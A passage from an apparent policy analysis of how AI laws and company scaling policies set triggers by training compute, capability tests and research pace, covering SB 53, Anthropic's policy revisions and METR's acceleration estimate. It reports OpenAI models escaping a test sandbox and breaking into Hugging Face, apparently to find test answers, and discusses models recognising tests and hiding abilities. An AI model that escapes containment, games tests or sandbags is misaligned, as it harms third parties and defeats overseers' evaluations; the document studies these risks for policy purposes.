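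One of the committee's own examples contradicted this. The analysis names R1 as one of four modern frontier models, but Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a twenty-fifth of the bill's compute threshold. So months before the law took effect, its definition already excluded a model that the committee considered to be at the frontier.

### A yearly review aimed at the frontier

In place of the attorney general's power, the act requires a yearly review. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The definitions change only if the legislature passes a new law.

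The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, and comments from academics, industry and others. It must also consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on these last three factors, which are the usual arguments for it. None of the listed factors concerns how closely a measure tracks danger. But the department has a general duty to keep the definitions in line with technology and scientific research, and the committee expected that it could propose criteria based on capabilities.

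The statute also calls for a definition that applies to models at the frontier of AI development, which makes sense if only the newest models are dangerous. But when algorithms improve, developers behind the frontier can soon build a model with the abilities that made last year's best model worrying. A review that follows the frontier could exclude such a model.

Timing is another weakness. The department accepted comments for its first review only until 1 June 2026, before the most relevant evidence of the year appeared. If it recommends a change by January 2027 and the legislature follows the same schedule as for SB 53, signed in September and in force the following January, the new definition would apply from January 2028. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a given ability will by then need one-ninth of the compute it needed when SB 53 took effect.

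### New York and Illinois

Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these laws with other American bills and the EU's rules. It finds that the American bills often combine a high compute threshold, modelled on President Biden's executive order, with a second test based on the cost of the compute or the company's revenue.

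The states differ more in what they require for the models they cover. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside evaluation, while California and New York dropped that requirement before their bills became law. An outside evaluator could find a sudden new ability that the developer's own tests missed, but only in a model that the law covers.

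### Frontier models that used less than 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who also co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, disclosed in a post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that some took much less. AI companies normally keep this information secret. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, these models include some that advanced the frontier of capabilities.

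*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's disclosed figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. California counts broadly the same training, so the disclosure matters more than it would if Anthropic had counted only pre-training.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. He therefore thinks regulators should also look at what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

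He also writes that people outside Anthropic have generally overestimated how much compute Claude models need. This weakens one of the practical arguments for compute thresholds. A cloud company can still check how much compute a customer used, but the public and officials who rely on published estimates may get the figure badly wrong. Without the disclosure, many people would probably still assume that SB 53 covered nearly every leading Claude model.

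McCandlish didn't name the models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN's post, points out that Mythos and Fable could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. He guesses that several Opus models, from 4.5 to 4.8, used less. If he is right, SB 53's definition covered Mythos but missed an earlier warning sign, Claude Opus 4.6, which IAPS described as a notable jump in hacking ability about two months before Mythos.

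A missed model of this kind may still face some scrutiny. If its training used more than 10^25 FLOP and Anthropic offers it in Europe, the EU's presumption applies. Anthropic can also voluntarily test a model and publish the results. But an American law that relies on voluntary testing and publication has little effect on the companies least inclined to do them.

### The Hugging Face breach

SB 53 apparently failed again in the summer of 2026. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, announced that an attacker had broken into its systems. OpenAI then disclosed that the attack had come from its models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging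 Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

Yet the state said the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This may be because the models used too little compute to count as frontier models, or because the breach was not a "critical safety incident" as the act defines it.

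The definition of an incident alone explains the outcome. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but only if the risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The act lists autonomous cyberattacks under catastrophic risk, so legislators had foreseen this sort of event but required a report only for harm on that scale.

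The one remaining category doesn't require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. This is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, and nobody had asked the models to escape. But even if the exclusion didn't apply, officials would have had to find both deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk.

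McCandlish blames the compute threshold for the law's failure to cover the incident, but he is in a poor position to know, since he also says that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. The threshold excluded the breach only if OpenAI's models used less than 10^26 FLOP. The law's definition of an incident excluded it regardless, so a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not have forced OpenAI to file a report.

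California's proposed remedies fit this explanation. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced the recommendations of a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations include wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, the power to order an emergency shutdown, and limits on self-improving AI. None of the headline proposals sets a new compute threshold.

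In a late compromise, legislators narrowed the definition of an incident by restricting several categories to events that actually cause harm. The same round of changes removed small models from the bill. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Whether to lower the line to 10^25

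When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 FLOP threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for models from large AI developers. McCandlish's main reason is that the higher threshold can miss highly capable models. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the change would probably newly cover more of Anthropic's models than of its competitors' models. This makes the proposal more credible, because a company trying to burden its rivals would normally choose a rule that affected them more.

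David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. He argued that rules meant for the most advanced AI would then also apply to much weaker systems. In his view, large companies could easily afford to comply, but smaller firms and independent developers would struggle, so regulation could protect established companies from competition.

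Sacks's figure and McCandlish's can both be correct. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below 10^26 FLOP, so a few could have been larger, and he was not describing other companies' models. Some leading models may well have used 10^27 FLOP. But others advanced the frontier with less than a tenth of that, so a developer doesn't need 10^27 FLOP to reach it. The largest training runs may use a hundred times as much compute as the proposed threshold, and some models that set records may use only a few times as much.

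Sacks is right that a lower threshold would cover more models that pose little danger. It would roughly double the number of models covered by the end of 2028, according to the forecast mentioned earlier. A well-funded start-up can also afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

How much this would hurt small companies depends on what the law requires of them. SB 53 has two tiers. A company with revenue below $500 million has to publish a short list of facts about each covered model and report serious incidents, which is cheap, while the expensive duties apply only to large companies. Anthropic's proposal also concerns large developers. Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against a federal law that applies the same duties to every developer above 10^25 FLOP than against a lower threshold in a law like California's.

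Exempting small companies could leave dangerous models unregulated. SB 53 does not cover a start-up that trains such a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither would a lower threshold that applied only to large developers. The legislature's finding about smaller companies describes this case. The best compromise is probably to apply a 10^25 FLOP threshold to everyone but keep the duties of small developers very light, so that officials at least know which models exist.

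### Drift, and a jump that came before the law

The 10^26 line failed mainly because of steady drift. The number comes from Biden's executive order of October 2023, which predates SB 53. If better algorithms have since reduced the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 2.5 to 3 each year, a task that required 10^26 FLOP then now requires between 3 and 6 × 10^24.

After that much drift, it hardly matters whether abilities rise gradually or steeply with compute. If a model just below the threshold had a 50% chance of succeeding at a task in 2023, a model just below it today would succeed about 95% of the time on the gradual curve from the first section and almost every time on the steep one.

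A second cause of the failure was that legislators expected training compute to grow fast enough to keep frontier models above 10^26 FLOP. Some training runs probably did grow that much, but Anthropic advanced the frontier with smaller ones. A compute threshold works only if developers keep using more compute for each training run, and better algorithms give them less reason to do so.

A jump in capabilities also contributed, but it came before the law. By January 2025, R1 had shown how much reasoning models could gain from a little extra training, eight months before the Assembly committee held its final hearing on SB 53. Legislators could have lowered the threshold in response, so the jump did not overtake a sound rule.

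The most plausible capability jumps of 2026 are Mythos and Claude Fable 5.2. If Nesov's reading is right, both may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, in which case the threshold covered them. One of the smaller Claude models could still have gained a new ability abruptly, because McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. But steady improvement is enough to explain why frontier models ended up below the threshold.

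Anthropic's pretraining results are consistent with this but can't settle the matter. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on the same day as McCandlish's disclosure. Loss has fallen over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. However, as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so the curve would not show a sudden gain from that stage.

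Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only two to two and a half years of algorithmic progress at the assumed rate, and the 10^26 figure is already more than three years old. If algorithms have improved at that rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP adopted today would be more lenient than 10^26 was when Biden signed his order.

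## Triggers set by tests of what a model can do

Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 fell outside California's law because its threshold counts the operations used in training. A capability threshold would have covered any of them that testers found dangerous, however little compute Anthropic had used. But good tests take skilled people weeks or months, so developers run them only at intervals. A rule based on these tests works only if capabilities don't change too much between them.

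### If-then commitments

Most capability thresholds are if-then commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, its developer must hold back release or further training until specific safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example is a model whose advice would give a malicious user a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get that advice from it, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

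Karnofsky's case for this design is that people can agree on it without agreeing about the future. Those who think the dangerous ability is close get safeguards soon, and those who doubt it will ever arrive expect the design to require little more than some tests.

The tests are the hard part of setting these triggers. In the ideal experiment, which nobody can run, researchers would give novices some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a pathogen, and compare them with a group without the model. Researchers can instead ask volunteers to do the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the AI over chat to see where advice helps most, then turn the transcripts into questions for models.

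The most common tests in 2024 were simpler still, such as sets of questions about biology and chemistry. Answering them is easier than guiding a novice through the work, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be dangerous, though one that does well may not be dangerous either.

A complete commitment therefore has five parts: a description of the danger, a cheaper test that warns of it, a safety buffer between the alarm and the danger, an interval after which the developer tests again, and the safeguards that an alarm requires.

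### How much can change between two tests

Let A be the level of capability that sets off the alarm and D the level that is dangerous. In the worst case, the last test found a model just below A. The next test comes in time only if

rise in capability between two tests < D − A

Every capability threshold relies on the unstated assumption that capability will not rise between one test and the next by more than the buffer, which is the gap between the alarm and the dangerous level of capability. A developer can test more often, which leaves less time for capability to rise between tests, or set the alarm lower, which enlarges the buffer. Choosing the testing interval or the alarm level requires some idea of how fast capability can rise.

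In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It also aimed for its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold rise in effective compute away from being dangerous. If this buffer was accurate, a model that passed the warning level just after one test would still need at least 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous when the next test caught it. This margin let training continue during testing.

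If effective compute at the frontier grows tenfold a year, a 1.5-fold margin lasts about two months. Within a single training run, it can last much less time. A 90-day run that ends with twelve times the previous model's compute goes from four to six times that model's compute in 15 days.

If the horizontal axis of the two-curve model from the first section is read as effective compute, the curves show how much an AI system's success rate can change over a fourfold interval. At the steepest point of the gradual curve, a fourfold increase in compute raises the success rate from 34% to 66%. On the steep curve, the same increase raises it from about 0.1% to 99.9%.

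More frequent tests can still miss a sharp rise in capability. Anthropic thought that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute, but on the steep curve one doubling can raise a model's success rate from 3.5% to 96.5%. To be sure of testing a model while its success rate is between 10% and 50%, a developer would have to test at every 26% increase in effective compute, or about every five weeks at the pace of frontier development.

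If capability rises that steeply, safety depends mainly on the buffer. Suppose a 50% success rate counts as dangerous. On the gradual curve, a model with a sixth of the effective compute needed to reach that rate succeeds 15% of the time, so a harmless imitation of the dangerous task can serve as the warning test. On the steep curve, the same model succeeds about once in 27 million attempts, so testers need an easier task that models master at about a sixth of the effective compute.

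The next table shows what happens if they misjudge that distance. It assumes that the developer tests at every fourfold rise and that one test falls just short of the alarm level, so the first model to set off the alarm is almost fourfold past that level.

| True gap between alarm and danger | Position of the first model to set off the alarm | Success, gradual curve | Success, steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|
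| 6-fold | 1.5 times below the danger level | 40% | 2% |
| 4-fold | At the danger level | 50% | 50% |
| 3-fold | 1.3 times above it | 57% | 94% |
| 2-fold | 2 times above it | 66% | 99.9% |

If the gap is truly sixfold, the steep curve is safer than the gradual one, because the model that sets off the alarm can hardly do the task yet. If the gap is only threefold, that model nearly always succeeds on the steep curve, while on the gradual curve the same overestimate of the gap adds 17 percentage points to the success rate. A capability threshold can still be useful when an ability jumps, but it becomes very sensitive to the size of the gap, which nobody can measure until a model has the dangerous ability. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues can forecast abilities that no model shows yet, but only about fourfold ahead at best.

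A new training method can also use up the whole buffer at once. By the rough estimate given earlier, DeepSeek's R1 improved on V3 by as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have, and it came out less than four weeks later. Anthropic's rule might not have required a developer to test in between, because three months had not passed and Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set, which largely misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A careful company would test a new kind of model anyway.

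### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of surviving and copying themselves without human help. If a test triggered a warning before the next level's security was ready, the company would pause training.

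The policy also covered sudden jumps in capability. If a model had already passed the dangerous level during training, staff would immediately lock down its parameters, and executives would decide whether to delete them. If the test that triggered this response turned out to be too cautious, the company could write a new one and continue.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. More seriously, the tests in one area were never designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company had no technique for predicting the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because, at the time, capabilities improved "more smoothly with scale".

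This is a rare case of a company stating its assumption about how capabilities progress. The assumption was reasonable given the evidence up to then, but OpenAI had released the first reasoning models a month earlier, and frontier models have since improved about twice as fast on Epoch AI's index.

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published with the review, replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much further training and research would improve test results. It kept the fourfold trigger but extended the calendar interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. The change makes sense if capabilities grow gradually, but if they grow steeply, a thorough test can come too late and be less useful than a quick one.

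Anthropic's own estimates imply that the extra three months between tests could take a model from just inside a sixfold buffer to outside it. The company guessed that improvements made after pre-training were equivalent to a threefold rise in effective compute per year. Suppose a model is almost due for testing on both counts, with nearly four times the effective compute from pre-training and nearly a full interval of later improvements. Its effective compute could then be 4 × 3^(1/4), or 5.3, times that of the last model tested under the old three-month interval, and 4 × 3^(1/2), or 6.9, times under the new six-month one.

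Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. If a model was only just below, the official in charge of the policy could allow less than the usual fourfold increase before the next test. These rules deal well with unclear results, but they don't help much with a jump, because on the steep curve the last model before the jump tests clearly below every threshold and nobody has a reason to be cautious.

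Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has revised it four times since. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July.

| Version | When the company must assess models | Margin before the danger | Response to a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | Sixfold effective compute | Pause training until the security is ready |
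| 2.2, May 2025 | Fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of later improvements | Informal forecast | Upgrade safeguards, or restrict release and training |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models | No fixed margin | Explain the risk and the decision in public |

A Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic has released, and any internal models that pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Anthropic has to explain in the report whether the benefits justify the risk. If it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. For a riskier model used only inside the company, it has 30 days after recognising the risk to publish the analysis.

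These extra analyses respond to a jump after it has happened. The policy no longer requires a test at any set multiple of effective compute, so it doesn't limit how far a model can advance between assessments. The analyses depend on staff noticing that a model is significantly more capable, which is easy if many abilities jump together but hard if only one does. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which lists among the limitations of its case on misaligned models that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

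In the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations. One is when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Another is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic can't match their safeguards. An April revision made explicit that the company may also pause whenever it sees fit.

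It did so seven months later. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. A company can pause without being required to, but outsiders can't count on a voluntary pause.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

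OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. Karnofsky's primer describes the 2024 versions, which handled warnings differently.

OpenAI rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. It would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or below, and develop it further only if that rating was high or below. The levels provided a safety margin, because a high rating was a sign that the model might reach critical next. This works if models stay at each level long enough for tests to detect it. If a model went from medium to critical between two tests, OpenAI wouldn't learn that it should have stopped development until the model already had the critical capability.

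Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels and ran early-warning tests meant to go off before a model reached one. If its safeguards weren't ready by then, the company would stop release or development, or add measures such as a more precise warning test. A second test is a sensible way to settle a close call if capabilities grow gradually, but if they jump, it gives the company a reason to keep training just when a model may be about to reach a critical level. Google also decided case by case which safeguards each level required, so it could still be starting to discuss safeguards after an alarm, when the other two companies had already had that discussion.

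### When no test marks the crossing

Gradual growth makes the buffer reliable, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) gave this as a reason for rewriting the policy. The company had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to one, but nobody could establish whether they had crossed it.

Anthropic's main example is biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, because the tests are easier than actually causing harm. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

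In the two-curve model, even a larger test may not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, and 20 novices attempt a task with a model's help. If ten succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. On the gradual curve, that range covers a sevenfold difference in effective compute, or about ten months of progress at the frontier. Throughout those months, a company could honestly argue either that its models had crossed the threshold or that they hadn't. Testing 200 novices shortens the uncertain period to about three months. On the steep curve, it lasts one month even with 20 novices, so the crossing is much easier to recognise, though harder to foresee.

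A company that is genuinely unsure for ten months whether a model has crossed a threshold also has a reason to decide that it has not. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, explain that this was part of Anthropic's case for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

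There are signs that developers move thresholds as their models approach them. In 2024, Anthropic concluded that models reaching its original threshold for surviving and copying themselves didn't need stronger safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only required more testing. In February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

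Neither change proves bad faith. The company had called some of the early autonomy tasks placeholders, and when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 it had promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because it had learned something or because the threshold had become inconvenient.

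When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, it added the safeguards anyway, and in May 2025 it activated the level 3 safeguards for the relevant models. It could do this because those safeguards were feasible. Higher levels might have required protection against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report on the theft of model parameters calls "currently not possible". If a company can't build the safeguards, treating a model as over the threshold means stopping, and Anthropic was no longer willing to promise to do that on its own.

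Williams and Freund were at first mainly critical. They think Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the promise to pause. A pause would have been a costly and credible signal of danger, whereas a report that admits high risk but defends the release won't have the same effect. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic also continues to set its own goals, assess its own progress and decide what to redact.

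They became more favourable after a closer look. They had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the second version of the policy had a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. The new reports also cover risky internal models and explain why the company went ahead, which no other frontier developer did in a structured way. They note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

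The evidence from gradual growth is compatible with both views. A promise to stop at a line is weak if the company that made it also decides where the line is and whether a model has crossed it. Publishing the evidence helps outsiders object, but letting them make the judgement is a more direct remedy. Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed important information from the public report, though its oversight trust can ask for one at any time. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further by proposing that federal law require testing, auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators wouldn't shorten the ten months of doubt, but they would have less reason to resolve it in the company's favour.

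### Benchmark scores as formal lines

A legislature could try to avoid these arguments by setting the trigger at a specific score on a named benchmark, such as 60%. Anyone can check whether a model reached that score, and the company can't redefine it. But a fixed score has other problems, which also depend on whether capabilities improve smoothly or jump.

A benchmark can saturate, which means that models get nearly everything right and the test no longer distinguishes between them. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this within eight months of its launch, while California's procedure for changing a definition takes about a year. Legislators could therefore choose a benchmark on which no model did well, and every leading model could pass the threshold before the law applied. A fixed score works as a trigger only if capabilities grow slowly and steadily, or if an official can replace the benchmark quickly.

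Chance also affects which models cross a threshold. A model with a true success rate of 55% will still score under 50% on about 13% of tests with 100 questions. A developer who could choose among five equally good versions of the test would have an even chance of finding one on which the model scored below 50%. This matters more on the gradual curve, where many models are close to a threshold, than on the steep curve, where most models either fail almost every question or get almost every one right. Legislators can reduce the problem by specifying the questions and the number of attempts in advance, but once the questions are public, they can end up in training data.

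A model may also score below its real ability. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester may mistake a refusal for inability. Anthropic's policies therefore called for tests on versions without this training. Testers may also fail to give the model the tools, prompts or time that a determined attacker would use. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such additions can improve performance by the same amount as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times, so a test that leaves them out can use up a sixfold buffer before the model is trained any further.

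A model may itself cause a test to understate its abilities. In 2023 Anthropic expected that a future model might understand its situation well enough to hide abilities during some tests. Its August 2026 report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert abilities, than the company believes. If models begin to hide an ability only once they are good at recognising tests, scores could rise smoothly for years and then stop rising while the ability continued to grow, which would make even a regular trend in the scores misleading.

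These errors all lower benchmark scores, so a low score is a poor reason to exempt a model from a rule. A high score is a better reason to apply the rule, provided that the model hasn't memorised the answers.

### A halt at a two-month time horizon

One proposal would halt AI development once METR's time horizon passes two months, that is, once models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. In principle this measure never saturates, because testers can always add longer tasks. Regulators would also get earlier warnings as the horizon passes a day, a week and a month.

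The timing of those warnings depends on a steady doubling time. Between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon doubled about every four months. METR's method gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of nearly five hours. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, which is roughly six doublings more. At an unchanged pace, the halt would come around the end of 2027. The uncertainty in the Opus 4.5 estimate alone moves that date by more than a year, from spring 2027 to spring 2028. If the drafters meant two calendar months, counting nights and weekends, the halt would come eight months later.

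The last obvious warning, a horizon of one month, would come four months before the halt. A break in trend that doubled the pace would cut those four months to two. A step could remove the warning. If a model appeared seven months ahead of the trend, as Mythos did on exploits, the horizon could go from less than three weeks to two months in a single release.

Measurement would also be slow. To establish a two-month horizon, METR would need tasks of about that length and a way to estimate how long people take to complete them. Timing even one person on one such task takes two months, which is half the time the horizon has recently taken to double. Evaluators would have to prepare the tasks well in advance or extrapolate from shorter ones, and extrapolation again assumes that success keeps declining with task length as it has so far.

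The time horizon is also a general measure, based mostly on software tasks, so it isn't tied to a particular danger. A model with a horizon of a few days may already be able to carry out an attack of many short steps, while one with a two-month horizon in programming may be no help in a laboratory. The proposal makes more sense as a limit on overall autonomy than as a test for any one weapon, with the limit set early enough that an error of a doubling or two doesn't matter.

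## Triggers set by the speed of AI research

The proposed halt at a two-month time horizon would come four months after the last clear warning, but only if the horizon keeps doubling every four months. The warning time for any trigger set at a capability level depends on the pace of progress. A pace-based trigger instead imposes obligations when AI capabilities start to improve faster than they used to, whatever the models can do at the time.

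The main reason to watch the pace of AI research is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Because each better model speeds up the research on the next, capability can grow smoothly and still end up growing too fast for any rule that officials review once a year.

### What a faster pace does to a yearly review

Suppose regulators test the most capable models once a year, using a measure that doubles at a regular pace, such as the length of tasks models can complete. They set a warning level at one-eighth of the dangerous level, three doublings below it. Models may reach the warning level the day before a review or the day after one, and in the second case officials would have almost a year less to respond.

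| Doubling time | Time from warning level to danger | Chance that a yearly review falls in between | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | 100% | 18 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 100% | 6 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 50% | 6 weeks |
| 1 month | 3 months | 25% | 11 days |

In the last column, a review that comes too late counts as zero warning. When the doubling time falls from four months to two, the average warning shrinks to a quarter of its former length, because the gap between warning and danger is shorter and a review is also less likely to fall within it. Quarterly reviews would bring the average back up to four and a half months.

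A feedback loop can shorten the doubling time again and again. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The first yearly review then finds four doublings instead of the expected three, which is fast but not alarming. The next six months bring six more, a further 64-fold rise. All the doublings together would take

4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 months

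so on paper the measure reaches infinity four months before the second yearly review. In reality something would slow it down first, perhaps a shortage of chips or experiments that nobody can hurry. But the curve contains no jump, and a regulator who waited for one would never see it.

Nobody knows whether AI research will follow such a curve. It depends on whether better AI researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

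### Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds

Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for automated research that the company can meet in two ways. It could have a model able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". For the second, it compares the rate with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

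Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2025, also has two criteria for its "Critical" level of self-improvement. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist" agent. The second is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

OpenAI's threshold for pace is much higher than Anthropic's, and the company has to observe the acceleration before the criterion applies. If "several months" means six, its models would by then have advanced by two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate. The consequence is also more drastic, because OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has worked out adequate safeguards. Neither company names a test for whether it has met its threshold for pace, and OpenAI defines a generational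 improvement only by example.

Doubling the rate of AI progress can require algorithms to improve three times as fast as usual. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If training compute still grows only threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

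Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this reasoning to the researchers themselves. They need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to have them. In a simple economic model that gives both equal weight,

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays the same, researchers must get nine times as much done to triple the pace of AI research. Cotra estimates that they must get four to nine times as much done at first, and perhaps ten times after several months, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, surprisingly close to these estimates, though the model behind the estimates is crude and the reports are only impressions.

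In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 and total progress by about 21%. A trigger based on doubled productivity would therefore apply long before one based on doubled progress. Anthropic's threshold, as first worded in February 2026, could be read either way. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress and described the change as minor. Productivity would have been a better early warning if it could be measured reliably.

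### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The fullest outside evidence on the pace of AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

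METR's access was unusually deep. The data included test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out.

The published estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

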